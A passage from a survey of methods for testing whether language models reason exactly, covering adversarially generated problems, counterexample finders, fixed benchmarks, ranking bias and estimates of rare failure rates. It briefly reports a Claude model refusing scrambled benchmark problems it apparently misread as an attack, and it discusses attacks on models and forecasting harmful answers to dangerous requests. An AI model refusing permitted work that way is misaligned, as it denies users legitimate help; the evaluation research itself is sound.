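The lowest score is unlikely to be pure luck. If Llama had a 77 percent chance of solving each new problem, there would be about a 2 percent chance that at least one of ten sets scored 45 percent or lower. In all five pairs, the more accurate hypothesis also led to harder problems, although in two pairs the difference was a single problem.

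A random baseline would consist of problems that Llama wrote in the same way but without a hypothesis. The MATH set is a poor substitute, because people wrote its problems and they may differ in other ways. Fu and colleagues also point out that the topic may not be the cause of the failures, and that the model might instead be struggling with the wording, with long solutions, or with some other skill the problems require.

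### Evolutionary and trained problem writers

*EvolMathEval* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary search to write problems. Its program chooses the answer before building equations around it, so the reference answer is known from the start. Mutations add irrelevant equations, background stories or misleading clues. The program can also join two problems. If the answer to one is 12 and the other begins with 30 apples, the program replaces the 30 with X and adds that X is 2.5 times the first answer.

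Problems with a low difficulty score go through another round. The score combines features such as the number of words and the share of text without mathematics, weighted by how they relate to the accuracy of several models. It does not use the target model's own errors. A language model's rating of each problem's difficulty received a negative weight, because the models tended to do slightly better on problems it rated as harder. This is a reason not to rely on one model to predict which problems will be difficult for another.

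On altered versions of GSM8K and two other public datasets, accuracy fell by 48 percent on average. Some of these failures are weak evidence against exactness. One mutation adds an approximate relation between the unknown and another quantity, and another adds ambiguous statements about the problem's quantities. Wang and colleagues attribute 77 to 100 percent of the errors on the problems they examined to models using such statements as shortcuts instead of the exact equations. A careful solver would prefer the exact equations, but only if the added statement doesn't contradict them. Of the generated problems, 99.3 percent passed an automatic check, but it tests only whether the original formulas are still in the text. People also reviewed a 30 percent sample for readability and coherence.

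Joining two problems gives cleaner evidence. DeepSeek-V3 solved 74 percent of single problems, but only 36 percent of problems of the same type when they came first in a pair, even though solving the first problem requires nothing from the second.

A writer can also learn from many models at once. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, had 35 language models attempt 2,000 mathematics problems. They then estimated each model's ability θ and each problem's difficulty d, using a formula from educational testing:

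P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. Another network learned to predict from the text alone which of two problems is harder. Its predictions provided one reward for training an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite problems. The model received a second reward when GPT-5-mini judged the rewritten problem correct.

On the rewritten competition problems, the accuracy of 26 models fell by an average of 21.73 percent of its original value. A fall from 90 to 70 percent, for example, would count as 22 percent. The writer had learned what is hard for models in general, so it needed no access to the target model. But scores fall on any harder exam, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the models failed to understand the original problems.

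General language models that create new problems also produce many unusable ones. *Code2Math* (2026) describes agents that use code to develop harder versions of existing problems. The new versions must pass checks for solvability and difficulty. When Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote the problems, an average of 6.55 attempts failed, 5.71 of them at the solvability check. Gemini 3 Pro more often failed because its problems were not hard enough.

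### Language models as finders of counterexamples

These attacks depend on a language model's skill at finding another model's faults. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, tested a similar skill on 324 faulty programs from the programming contest site Codeforces. The language model had to produce a valid input that made the program give a wrong output. A script checked that the input was valid, and the official solution supplied the correct output. The researchers had already excluded programs whose faults random inputs could expose within a minute.

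The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found where the program fails in less than 9 percent of cases. Its contest rating suggests it could have solved about 48 percent of the underlying problems from scratch. Seeing a correct solution helped little, raising its success rate from 8.6 to 9.3 percent.

Sinha and colleagues also had the models search for counterexamples by writing two programs, one to generate random inputs and a slow, simple one to calculate the correct outputs. On average, 35 percent of these attempts ended in a false counterexample, usually because the model's slow program was wrong. When the official solution replaced that program, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0 to 15.1 percent.

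These models date from early 2025 or before, and researchers have since trained models specifically to find counterexamples. To get enough false statements for training, they take proved theorems and remove a condition. For example, any whole number that is even and divisible by 3 is also divisible by 6. Without the word "even", the statement is false, and 9 is a counterexample. A counterexample must violate the removed condition, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it.

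*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated about 575,000 candidate statements in this way. One small model proposes a counterexample, another writes a proof that it works, and the proof checker Lean checks the proof. Training also gives a smaller reward for proving that some object violates the removed condition, so the model can still learn from a failed attempt. On 1,058 problems based on textbooks of counterexamples, the trained system solved 222 at the first attempt, while the best other model solved 127.

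It also disproved 213 of 3,000 statements taken from an automated prover's reasoning steps, compared with 144 for the best other models. This test comes closer than the others to attacking a model's reasoning. Some of the remaining statements may be true, so the share of false statements it disproved is unknown.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formal proof with a short program for each statement that checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model initially succeeded on 30 percent of new statements. Training it to imitate correct counterexamples raised the success rate to 35 percent, and rewarding it for counterexamples that passed the check raised the rate to 50 percent. Six commercial models scored between 42 and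 58 percent.

As a serious side effect of imitation training, the model called 70 percent of true theorems false when asked to judge them. As a counterexample to a theorem about limits of continuous functions, it gave the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1. Their limit does jump at 1, but they do not converge in the way the theorem requires.

In the question format used for training, the model initially recognised 27 percent of true theorems. This fell to zero after imitation training, then rose to 66 percent after training that rewarded only complete success. It rose to only 33 percent when the reward included partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, because a bad counterexample then earned more than declining to give one. If a program checks the counterexamples, an attacker that always claims to have found one only wastes computing time. Without that check, even an exact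 model would appear to fail.

### Where the reference answers come from

The methods obtain their reference answers in very different ways:

| Source | Reference answer | What checking found |
|---|---|---|
| Barker and colleagues | The original's formula with new numbers | Automatic checks rejected 61 percent of the GSM8K problems |
| Hou and colleagues | The original answer | People judged 3 of 120 failing examples invalid |
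| Fu and colleagues | Agreement between three stronger models, plus checks by people | The most accurate hypotheses led to more flawed problems |
| Wang and colleagues | An answer chosen before the problem exists | 0.7 percent of problems failed the formula check |
| Li and colleagues, *RIDE* | The writer's answer, checked by GPT-5 and people | GPT-5 removed unsolvable problems and wrong answers |
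| Sinha and colleagues | The official solution | 35 percent of attempts ended in a false counterexample when models wrote their own reference programs |
| Zouak and colleagues | A checking program for each statement | A person disagreed with 4 of 177 decisions |
| Li and colleagues, *Learning to Disprove* | A proof that Lean checks | Some statements did not match the original mathematics |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Barker and colleagues' checks were strict and probably rejected many sound problems. Hou and colleagues' figure covers only problems that the verifier had already accepted, but their sample has the advantage of consisting of failures, where faulty problems are concentrated.

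Suppose that 2 percent of new problems have a wrong reference answer, and that the target model fails on 3 percent of the sound ones. If it gives the correct answer to every faulty problem, all of those count as failures, and the share of reported failures that are false is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.40

An audit of all the new problems would find only 2 percent faulty, but 40 percent of the reported failures would be the attacker's errors. If the target model failed on only 0.1 percent of sound problems, that share would rise to about 95 percent. Reference answers therefore have to be more accurate when the target model is more reliable.

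Agreement between models becomes less useful for the same reason. Fu and colleagues could use DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5 to supply answers because all three are stronger than Llama 3.3. If the target were the strongest model available, the weaker models might agree on a wrong answer and mark the target's correct one as a failure. Formulas, preset answers and checked proofs do not require a stronger model, though a language model may still make mistakes when translating between them and ordinary English.

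## Comparisons with other kinds of test set

Researchers also look for weaknesses with tests that do not adapt to the target model. They draw fresh problems from a generator, alter existing problems by fixed rules, or collect questions that earlier models got wrong. Every model can answer the same questions, so models are easier to compare than with a live search, but the questions may miss a particular model's faults.

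### Fresh problems from a generator

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on randomly generated satisfiability problems. Its program draws random clauses until it has an unsatisfiable formula of the required size, then reverses literals until the formula becomes satisfiable. This gives two nearly identical formulas with opposite answers. The test set has 140 such pairs, with 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable.

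The researchers combined five tasks, ranging from deciding whether a formula is satisfiable to finding a minimal group of clauses that contradict one another. They presented each formula in mathematical notation, in the file format that solvers read, and as two kinds of story about friends who like different cookies. A solver checks every answer, so any valid solution counts. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored highest with 56 percent, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 42 percent.

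On the yes-or-no task, a model gets credit only if it is right about both formulas in a pair. This matters because some models answer "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave that answer for 88.3 percent of unsatisfiable formulas. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that this tendency gave several of their 12 models misleadingly high scores, and they too began to require correct answers on both formulas. Under this rule, GPT-5, from 2025, did well on formulas with few variables but worse as the number of variables grew.

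A generator can produce any number of problems, but someone has to choose its settings, and settings that make problems hard for a solver may not make them hard for a language model. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas with almost the same number of clauses per variable. At the largest sizes, the solver Glucose hit about 51 times as many dead ends on one family as on the other. On the family that was harder for Glucose, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were 20 and 17 points less accurate, but Llama 4 was 32 points more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that models were less accurate on formulas that required more decisions from solvers, but larger formulas usually require more decisions, so size may explain their result.

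Verma also renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in five unsatisfiable textbook formulas. Each requires every pigeon to have its own hole when there is one more pigeon than there are holes. Llama 3.3 had classified all five correctly in their usual form, but it classified only 6.7 percent of the altered versions correctly. A generator that always wrote these formulas in the usual order would have missed this failure. An attacker could find it by trying different orders and using the model's answers to choose what to try next.

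A model cannot have memorised the answers to fresh problems, but developers can still train it on problems from the same generator. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 pairs of formulas with up to eight variables. It improved even on larger formulas, but training in mathematical notation helped very little with the same task in the other formats. A rising score may therefore partly reflect practice with one format. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes similar training, which uses symbolic solvers to teach language models logic.

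A random draw of problems doesn't depend on any model's errors, so it is a reasonable basis for ranking models on problems of that kind. But all the models should get the same draw. If two models each solve half the problems on average, and each gets its own 140, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from chance alone. Zhao and colleagues published their 140 generated pairs so that others could repeat the test, but the pairs are now a fixed test set that future models may have been trained on.

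The models' ranking also depends on how the problems are written. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points on one task when the solver format replaced mathematical notation, while GPT-4.1 was less sensitive to the format.

### Ready-made altered problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* applies 13 changes to the problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Some reverse the order of the words or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. Others mix two problems letter by letter, or insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives. A program can undo every change, so the reference answer is more likely to remain correct than when a language model paraphrases a problem. Where a change needs decoding, the question includes instructions.

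Golikov and colleagues tested eight models on their benchmark, with 8 or 16 attempts at each problem. After the changes, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B's fell by 47 percent and Nemotron-7B's by 53 percent. The comparison used average accuracy, so these drops do not come from counting a problem as failed after one wrong answer.

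These drops show that a model's success can depend on how the text is laid out. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish this instability from outright inability to do a task. But the layout may disrupt the model's reading rather than its reasoning. Qwen3 scored 16 percent on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, and about 1 percent when it ran up and down. The mathematics was the same both times, so the model was presumably failing to recover the question. Responses also counted as wrong if they reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, so a model that used many tokens to decode the text could run out before it finished the solution.

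A second experiment avoided the decoding issue by giving models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone.

Altered sets become less useful over time for two reasons. First, models improve, and by April 2026 the leading ones were losing few points on this set. Second, the original problems and answers are public and the changes don't affect the answers, so a model that recognises a problem may be able to recall its answer. The same programs can alter next year's competition problems, which solves the second difficulty but not the first.

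Every model gets the same changes, chosen without regard to any model's errors, but the scores can still be a poor guide to reasoning ability. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. The difficulty of the originals also matters. In *FormInv*, accuracy and consistency across paraphrases were closely linked on a set of easier theorems, but not on a harder set. On the harder set, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent of the nine tested.

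### Questions that earlier models got wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people but had already caused a model to fail. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. They kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and they added two models when selecting the variants. Four people then tried each original, and the researchers dropped the group if fewer than three succeeded. People answered the 136 remaining originals correctly 90.8 percent of the time.

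Each of the 18 models under test answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a group four times. The table gives both percentages for the five best models, with the stricter one also broken down for two types of question:

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
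|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |

The five models average 96.9 percent on one try and 85.8 percent on all 16. If every try had an independent 96.9 percent chance of success, the second figure would be only

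0.969¹⁶ ≈ 0.60

so the errors must be concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. It would get about 2.1 percent of the questions wrong on all four tries, and only about 0.4 percent wrong on some tries but not others. Most of its errors are therefore repeatable and not occasional slips.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. They gave 78 wrong answers to it and 11 to the other three combined. A set of past failures can reveal shared weaknesses like this one, much as LAVA's failing examples transferred between versions of RoBERTa. It is less likely to reveal a fault that is new in the target model.

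A test set built from models' failures becomes easier as developers fix those failures. Kelly and colleagues recommend refreshing such a set regularly, and they keep 432 of their questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

### How much the exam says about deduction

Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects. A model that counts four keys as five may still reason correctly from the number five.

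The exam has only eight questions on logical deduction, and models almost always solve them. People were least accurate on this type of question, so the requirement that three out of four people succeed probably removed many deduction problems. A test of exactness doesn't need that requirement, because a solver can supply the reference answer even for problems that most people would get wrong.

The questions on mathematics and algorithms are more relevant, since they include applying rules to symbols, sorting lists and editing strings. More reasoning helps a great deal on these questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 tries rose from 55.1 percent at low effort to 97.5 percent at high effort, while its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. None of the 18 models had a perfect score on the mathematical questions. GPT-6.2 Astra never refused a question or ran out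 of space, so its score of 98.3 percent means that it gave at least one wrong answer. If the reference answer is correct, this shows that the model is not exact on these tasks, although some of them test formatting instructions rather than deduction.

Some of the other errors do suggest faulty reasoning. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the changed version in the question. Smaller models sometimes worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

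### Bias against the models that supplied the failures

Suppose three models each get 10 percent of a large pool of questions wrong, and a tester keeps only the questions that model A got wrong. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0 percent. If model B's errors are unrelated to A's, B scores 90 percent. If model C is related to A and shares half of its errors, C scores 50 percent. The three models are equally accurate on the full pool, so the ranking comes entirely from the choice of questions.

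Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this for each model, each time ranking all 18 on the remaining questions. These questions were harder than the full set for every model except a few of the weakest, but almost every model fell in the ranking when the questions had been filtered using its own representations, often by several places.

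The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80 and 90 percent, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. When scores are this close together, a few answers can change the ranking. Filtering also kept a disproportionate share of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the apparent failures may have come from disputed reference answers.

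Developers now often use a panel of models instead of a single one. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) calculated how much this reduces the bias. Suppose developers keep a question if fewer than half of the panel solve it. One member's answer affects this decision only when the other members' answers don't settle it. Developers then keep the question if that member fails and remove it if the member succeeds. If the same answers are used for both selection and scoring, taking part can therefore lower the member's score on the remaining questions but never raise it.

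On BigCodeBench's programming tasks, being in a panel of 8 models lowered a model's score by 4.07 points, compared with 0.39 points in a panel of 96. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the drop was 6.48 points in a panel of 8 and 1.03 in a panel of 64.

The bias against relatives is smaller but harder to remove. When four of the eight panel members came from the same line of models, rather than one, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower relative to comparable models from other lines. Making the panel larger did not reduce the part of the penalty that came from a model's relatives, but spreading the seats across different lines helped.

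Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose developers had filtered the questions with eight models, four of them from the Llama 2 line. Among 154 models, Li found 36 pairs whose order clearly reversed on the remaining questions. In every pair, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. Models outside that line hardly changed order unless their scores were close to guessing. The developers also reviewed the questions after filtering them, so the filtering models may not be the only cause of the reversals.

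These results suggest some caution about the ranking in *Humanity's First Exam*. Its panel contained three Gemini models, three Claude models and one GPT model, and GPT models took four of the six highest places. None of the 18 ranked models was on the panel, so the direct penalty doesn't apply, but the Gemini and Claude models had more related models on it. An effect of 0.66 points, as Li found, would be small beside the 6.6-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a single try. However, Li's figure may not apply here, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question if even one panel model failed it.

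Bias can also enter when a model writes the test. *RankJudge* (2026) compared two tests for models that judge conversations, one written by GPT-5.5 and the other by Claude Opus 4.7. Changing the writer distorted the writer's own rank but barely changed the order of 19 other models. This result is encouraging for tests that leave the writer out of the ranking, but it does not cover questions selected from past failures.

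### Whether a live search can rank models

A live search gives each model different questions, so a higher attack success rate may mean a weaker model or a more effective attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of AI systems' safety have this fault because they use attack success rates that measure different things. The same problem arises in tests of reasoning, where Hou and colleagues' success rate against one model rose by 24 points just because they tried more versions of each problem.

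A fairer comparison would give every model the same starting problems, attacker, budget and type of access, and would rerun the unchanged problems equally often. Even then, the attacker may suit one model better than another. A tester can check for this by giving each model the failing examples found with the others and reporting those scores separately. This avoids scoring a model on problems chosen because it failed them, but a model would still be at a disadvantage if the comparison included closely related models, which may share its failures.

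This limits the use of a search for ranking models, but not for testing exactness, because a valid failing example counts against exactness whichever attacker found it.

### The case for fixed sets

A fixed set usually takes less work to run and needs no attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* requires 3,264 answers per model. A developer can run the same questions on each new version to see whether an old fault has returned. Differences between models are also easier to interpret, because no model gets harder questions than another.

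A fixed set can also show how often a model fails in ordinary use, if its questions are a random sample of what people ask. Someone adding random numbers would almost never notice the fault in the invented 20-digit adder, so a high attack success rate would mislead them about how often it fails. The search would be more useful to someone whose sums often contain long carries.

None of the three main test sets above is a sample of ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues used random formulas, Golikov and colleagues scrambled competition problems, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions because models had failed on them. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2 percent error rate on Kelly and colleagues' questions is not an estimate of how often it fails on everyday questions, and its error rate on easy questions is probably much lower.

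## What follows when a search finds no failure

If an attacker uses up its budget without finding a failing example, the model may be exact, it may have faults too rare for the search to reach, or the search may have been too weak to find even common faults. The lack of failures is not enough to tell which of these is true.

How much the tester learns from it depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose the tester thinks beforehand that the model is as likely to be exact as not. If the search exposes 80 percent of faulty models, an empty result raises the probability that this one is exact to

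0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

If the search exposes only 10 percent of them, the probability rises to just 0.53, and the tester has learned almost nothing.

### Searches that were too weak

The best-known case of weak searches comes from image recognition. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that had been presented at a leading conference that year as robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them relied on depriving the attacker of useful gradients. Redesigned attacks, under the same limits on changing the images, defeated six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0 and 9 percent, and defeated the other partly.

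Some of the defences used a step with no usable gradient to clean up the image before classifying it. An attacker that follows gradients then can't tell how to change the image, even if the network is easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues ran the step as usual to get the network's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This was accurate enough because the step changed the image only slightly. Other defences altered the image at random, which made the gradient from any single run misleading, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many runs.

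They also listed five signs that an attack is failing for reasons of this kind:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how far it may change the input.
- Random sampling finds failures that the attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

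Some of these signs are useful in tests of reasoning. In the chess experiments, random moves forced more errors than two of the purpose-built attackers, so finding no errors with either of those two would have meant little. The third sign does not apply, because an attacker with no limit on its changes can make any image classifier fail, whereas an exact adder would still answer correctly whatever the change to the sum. If the attacker never succeeds, however large the changes it is allowed, that could mean that the adder is exact or that the search does not work.

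A poor search can also show none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases of hidden gradients. Language models that write out their reasoning may hide gradients unintentionally, because gradients do not pass easily through the step of choosing each word.

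A more direct check is to run the same search on a model with a known fault. For example, a tester could train a copy of a number-comparing network to give the wrong answer on ties, then see whether the search finds a tie. Software testers similarly plant bugs in a program to see whether their tests catch them. If the search misses the planted fault, then finding no failure in the original network is weak evidence that its reasoning is exact. Success is evidence only that the search can find faults of a similar kind.

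### What random tests can bound

Random testing is slower at finding rare faults, but a clean run supports a definite statement about the failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of random inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is at least 5 percent only if

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The bound is 0.3 percent after a thousand tests and 3 in a million after a million tests.

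The hypothetical 20-digit adder fails on about 5.4 random sums in 100 million. If it passed a million random sums, the test would give a correct upper bound on its failure rate but would not reveal its fault. Someone who adds random numbers needs only that bound, but it doesn't show that the adder is exact, because 3/n stays above zero for any finite number n of random sums passed.

Establishing a low bound on the failure rate also takes many tests. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company that considers one crash worse than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles before trusting it, and by the 3/n rule it would need about 300 million miles without a crash for 95 percent confidence.

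The bound holds only for inputs from the distribution the tester sampled. If no input is more than k times as likely in actual use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test, so the bound becomes 3k/n. In random pairs of 16-bit numbers, one in 65,536 is a tie. If 5 percent of the pairs in actual use were ties, k would be at least 3,277, and a million tests without a failure would limit the failure rate in use to about 1 percent at best.

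The model must also stay the same throughout the test, and the questions must be new to it. A developer who finds a failure, retrains the model and then finds no failures on the same questions cannot use the rule.

### Why a search does not support the same bound

An attacker chooses each input based on earlier answers, or from a region that its designer thought promising, so its inputs are not independent draws from the distribution of interest. An attacker that never tries a tie, for example, could test a million pairs of 16-bit numbers and find no failure in a network that gets every tie wrong. The 3/n rule would then put the network's failure rate on random pairs below 3 in a million, when the true rate is about 15 in a million.

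The rule of three applies if the tester counts whole searches instead of questions. If 300 independent searches from random starting points all find no failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that another search of the same kind has less than about a 1 percent chance of finding one. But this doesn't bound a different attacker's chance of success, or how often the model fails in ordinary use.

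Inputs from a search can still help to estimate a failure rate if the tester knows how much more likely the search made each of them. Let ρ(x) be the probability of input x in the distribution of interest and q(x) its probability in the search. The tester draws inputs from q, and estimates the failure rate as the average of

e(x) · ρ(x) / q(x)

where e(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. For example, a tester could draw ties half of the time. Each tie then has a weight of (1/65,536) / (1/2), or 1/32,768. If the network fails on every tie and on nothing else, about 50 of 100 draws will be failures, and the estimate will be about 50/100 × 1/32,768, which is the true rate of 1/65,536. A hundred questions are enough because the tester knew where to look. If q gave ties no probability at all, the estimate would always be zero.

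### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

When nobody knows where to look, a system's earlier mistakes may give a clue. Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent in simulation, one that drives a car around a track and one that keeps a humanoid body standing. A failure was a collision with a wall or a fall. The finished agents rarely failed, but the weaker versions from earlier in training had failed often, and the researchers used those records:

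1. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
2. They drew many random starting conditions and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. They ran the finished agent from there, and repeated the process until it failed.

To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling: they sampled starting conditions in proportion to the square root of the predicted chance of failure, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They proved that this choice gives the estimate with the lowest variance when the predictions are right.

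| Number of runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure with random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate with random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are averages for the median of five agents. The last two give the number of runs needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. Training the humanoid agent took fewer than 300,000 runs, but 300,000 random tests would have had about a 6.5 percent chance of finding no failure. In a comparison of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 never failed during random testing, so the random tests could not rank them.

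A simpler attacker repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It needed about 10,000 runs to find a failure in the median humanoid case, and for one agent it never found one. That agent had learned to handle those starts but still had other faults.

The method assumes that the finished system fails in ways related to its earlier versions. That seems reasonable for an adder, since the Neural GPU still had the same difficulty after training on longer numbers, but at longer carries. The records of earlier versions would not show a fault that first appears late in training. If the predictor wrongly treats a dangerous region as safe, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

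### Estimating the probability of a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's most probable next token on random inputs. The models were small transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs were of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to see most of these events by chance.

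Two of their methods use importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that make the token more likely. Another, *quadratic logit decomposition*, uses many random inputs instead of searching for such inputs, and records the model's internal state just before each output. It splits each state into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the token. From 65,536 states it gets more than 4 billion combinations.

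The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently, so it can be wrong if they are correlated. For example, pairing every person with every hat would overestimate how often tall people wear tall hats if tall people avoid them.

Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates overall. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using the known true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. They did this because many raw estimates were zero and their measure of error does not allow zeros.

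*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that allows estimates of zero. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal states and scores each by how close the target token is to being the most probable. It discards the states that score below a threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies at random, then repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If half are kept each time, 30 stages are enough to reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion.

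This method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low. It draws new internal states from a fitted distribution, which does not always match the states that real inputs produce. It generally did better than quadratic logit decomposition when the measure of error treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, but worse when underestimates counted much more heavily. A tester worried about a dangerous failure may prefer the method that errs on the high side.

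None of these estimates can establish whether a model is exact. An estimate of zero may only mean that the method found no failures. An estimate above zero from internal states provides no failing example, and some of those states may not correspond to any valid input. The experiments also covered only single-token outputs on random text, whereas checking for a reasoning error usually requires comparing a longer answer with a reference answer that changes with the question.

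Wu and Hilton describe how a model could have a failure that no practical search would find. The model could calculate SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number, and fail only on inputs that give one particular number. Finding such an input is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that number by treating the function's output as random.

### Forecasting from the worst questions in a small sample

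A language model that samples its answers may still have some chance of failing a question that it answered correctly when tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances to predict failures in a much larger set of questions. They tested Claude models from 2024, mainly on requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, where a harmful answer counts as a failure. The same mathematics could apply to wrong answers.

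For each question in a small sample, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output. They convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high on the other. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst question in a larger set. Statistical theory predicts a line like this at the extreme end of many common distributions.

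Suppose the worst question in 100 has a failure probability of 0.1 percent (10⁻³), and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 1 percent (10⁻²). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 4.6 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 13 percent.

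Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 questions to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

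These forecasts assume that the later questions come from the same distribution as the sample, that the sample is large enough to show the trend at the extreme, and that failure probabilities rise gradually from one question to the next. If a model is completely reliable on almost every question but always fails on a few rare ones, the sample contains no trend to extrapolate, and the forecast could be close to zero even though the model is certain to fail on those few.

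Jones and colleagues compare their approach with searches that optimise for a failure. Such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss real ones by changing the wrong part of the input or by getting stuck before it reaches the worst case.

### Checking every input

When a search finds no failure, only a proof can guarantee that none exists, and the simplest proof is to test every valid input. A small network that processes a million inputs a second would take about 72 minutes to test all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) pairs of 16-bit numbers. Wu and Hilton ran this many inputs for each combination of their eight kinds of text and three models, so testing this many is quite practical.

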